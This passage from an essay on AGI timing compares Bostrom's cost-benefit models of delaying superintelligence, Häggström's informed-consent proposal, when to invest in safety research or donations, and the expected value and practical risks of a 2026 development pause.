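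Government spending does not show that people are indifferent to extinction, though Bostrom is right about how governments spend their money. Giving some weight to humanity's survival, as well as to the survival of people now alive, would lead to a longer wait. In the simple model above, with today's death rate of 0.8%, someone who weighted the two equally would wait about 16 years. A longtermist, counting future lives, would give nearly all the weight to humanity's survival and wait close to 30 years.

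Another difficulty is that Bostrom's models count a 20% chance that everyone dies the same as a certainty that one person in five dies. He says in a footnote that the risk can also stand for the share of people who die at the launch. Most people would refuse to kill a fifth of humanity so that the rest could live for centuries. Yet for anyone who cares about later generations, the 20% chance of extinction is even worse, because it could leave no one to have descendants. Bostrom has replied that choosing people to kill may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. This is a fair distinction, but it depends on how the deaths come about, which his models leave out.

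Häggström would require informed consent. He accepts that requiring it from every person on Earth would amount to a ban, so he proposes requiring it from a solid majority. Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent. A majority could still impose a deadly risk on everyone else, but Häggström's condition would at least take the decision away from a few company leaders.

The models also allow only two outcomes, a long life or immediate death. In a case such as Greaves's secret lock-in, people might live for centuries under a regime they could never remove, and a longer life would then be part of the harm.

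### When work on the danger does most good

People who have no say over the launch still have to decide when to work or spend money on making it safer, a question Ord considered in 2014. Work close to the danger is usually better targeted, because by then people know what the technology looks like. A researcher in 1990, for example, could not have tested a language model for deception. But early work can do more if it sets the direction of a field that is still small, or if it trains and recruits people who will do the targeted work later.

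Short timelines reduce the value of training and recruitment. Suppose a researcher can either work on safety directly or spend two years training four others and then work alongside them. If AGI arrives in two years, direct work produces two years of research, while training produces none. If AGI arrives in 20 years, direct work produces 20 years of research, but training produces 90, because five people each work for 18 years.

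Donors also have to choose between giving now and giving later. The economist Philip Trammell has argued that a patient donor can often do more good by investing money and giving it away later. Because most people prefer to spend early, patient investors can earn a return by waiting. At 5% a year above inflation, $100 million becomes $163 million after ten years. But if AGI arrives before then, the money may come too late to affect how it turns out. If money buys equally useful work now and in ten years, but is worthless after AGI arrives, saving for ten years is better only if the chance of AGI in that time is below 39%.

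Current forecasts fall on both sides of that figure. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave less than a 20% chance of AGI by 2036, so a donor who trusts them should save. The Metaculus forecast of even odds by 2033 would favour spending now. The decision also depends on how much useful work extra money can buy this year. If only a few people can do the work, doubling the budget may mostly raise their salaries.

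Planning for the earliest plausible date can cause losses that are hard to reverse, even though people who expect AGI in 2028 and are wrong still have time to adjust. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive in two years or in 20. A researcher who works directly gains two years of research if it comes early and gives up 70 if it comes late, so direct work is better only if a year of research is worth more than 35 times as much when AGI is near. That might be true for someone who can influence a leading company's safety decisions this year, but hardly for every student and foundation.

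Early arrival of AGI arguably deserves more attention than its probability alone would suggest, because only people already working in the field can do much about AGI in 2028, whereas many people now at school will be able to help if it comes in 20 years. This supports putting more effort into urgent work, but not all of it. If the field spent everything on preparing for 2028 and AGI didn't arrive, it would reach 2035 with little money, few new researchers and a record of false alarms.

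### The calls to slow down in 2026

An open letter in July 2026 argued for slower AI development. Amodei argued for the same in a September essay, hoping to gain "an extra year or two". Earlier that year, Häggström had criticised him for insisting in *The Adolescence of Technology* that developers had to keep pushing forward.

The value of waiting two more years depends on how dangerous AI is and how well researchers use the time. At the present rate, 124 million people die every two years. If only people now alive count, a two-year delay could lose at most that many lives, and only if a safe superintelligence could have stopped nearly all deaths as soon as it was launched. If the risk that a launch kills everyone is 20% and research cuts it by a tenth each year, waiting two years lowers it to about 16% and saves around 300 million expected lives out of eight billion. With a starting risk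 of 5%, waiting saves only 76 million, and it breaks even at a starting risk of about 8%.

If safety research went as fast as Bostrom expects, a two-year delay just after AGI would cut the risk from 20% to about 10% and save almost 800 million expected lives. A longtermist would want the delay even if the risk were much lower, since its only downside would be the small background chance that something else destroyed humanity first. These results depend heavily on the assumed rate of safety progress, which nobody knows how to measure. If safety research barely advanced, someone who counts only the living would see almost no benefit in the delay.

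Opponents can accept this arithmetic and still object to how a pause would work in practice. Bostrom lists many ways in which one could backfire:

- It could come too early, so that people thought it pointless and refused to pause again when it would help more.
- Development could move to less careful companies or countries, or into military projects that a civilian ban did not cover.
- Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced in a sudden jump once it ended.
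- The powers needed to enforce a pause could outlast it and make government more authoritarian.
- A temporary pause could become a permanent ban, and nobody would ever get the benefits.

The last danger is indefinite delay, which could happen without anyone intending it. Bostrom compares it to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Each time the launch date arrived, the people in charge might prefer to wait a little longer, particularly if they were healthy and comfortable. Competition between developers makes this unlikely today, but a single world authority could keep postponing the launch.

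These objections apply more to some kinds of pause than to others. If the leading company uses its lead to do more safety work, no government needs new powers, and the pause ends when a rival catches up, which may take only a few months. A government could impose a longer pause, but foreign developers would not have to obey. A worldwide ban with strict inspections would bind them too, but it would be the hardest kind of pause to lift.

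Bostrom thinks a more limited agreement might work if American and Chinese developers were equally advanced when dangerous systems were close. Both sides could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle. The 1972 treaty on missile defences took two and a half years to negotiate, which would be longer than the pause, so governments would need to agree on the inspections beforehand.
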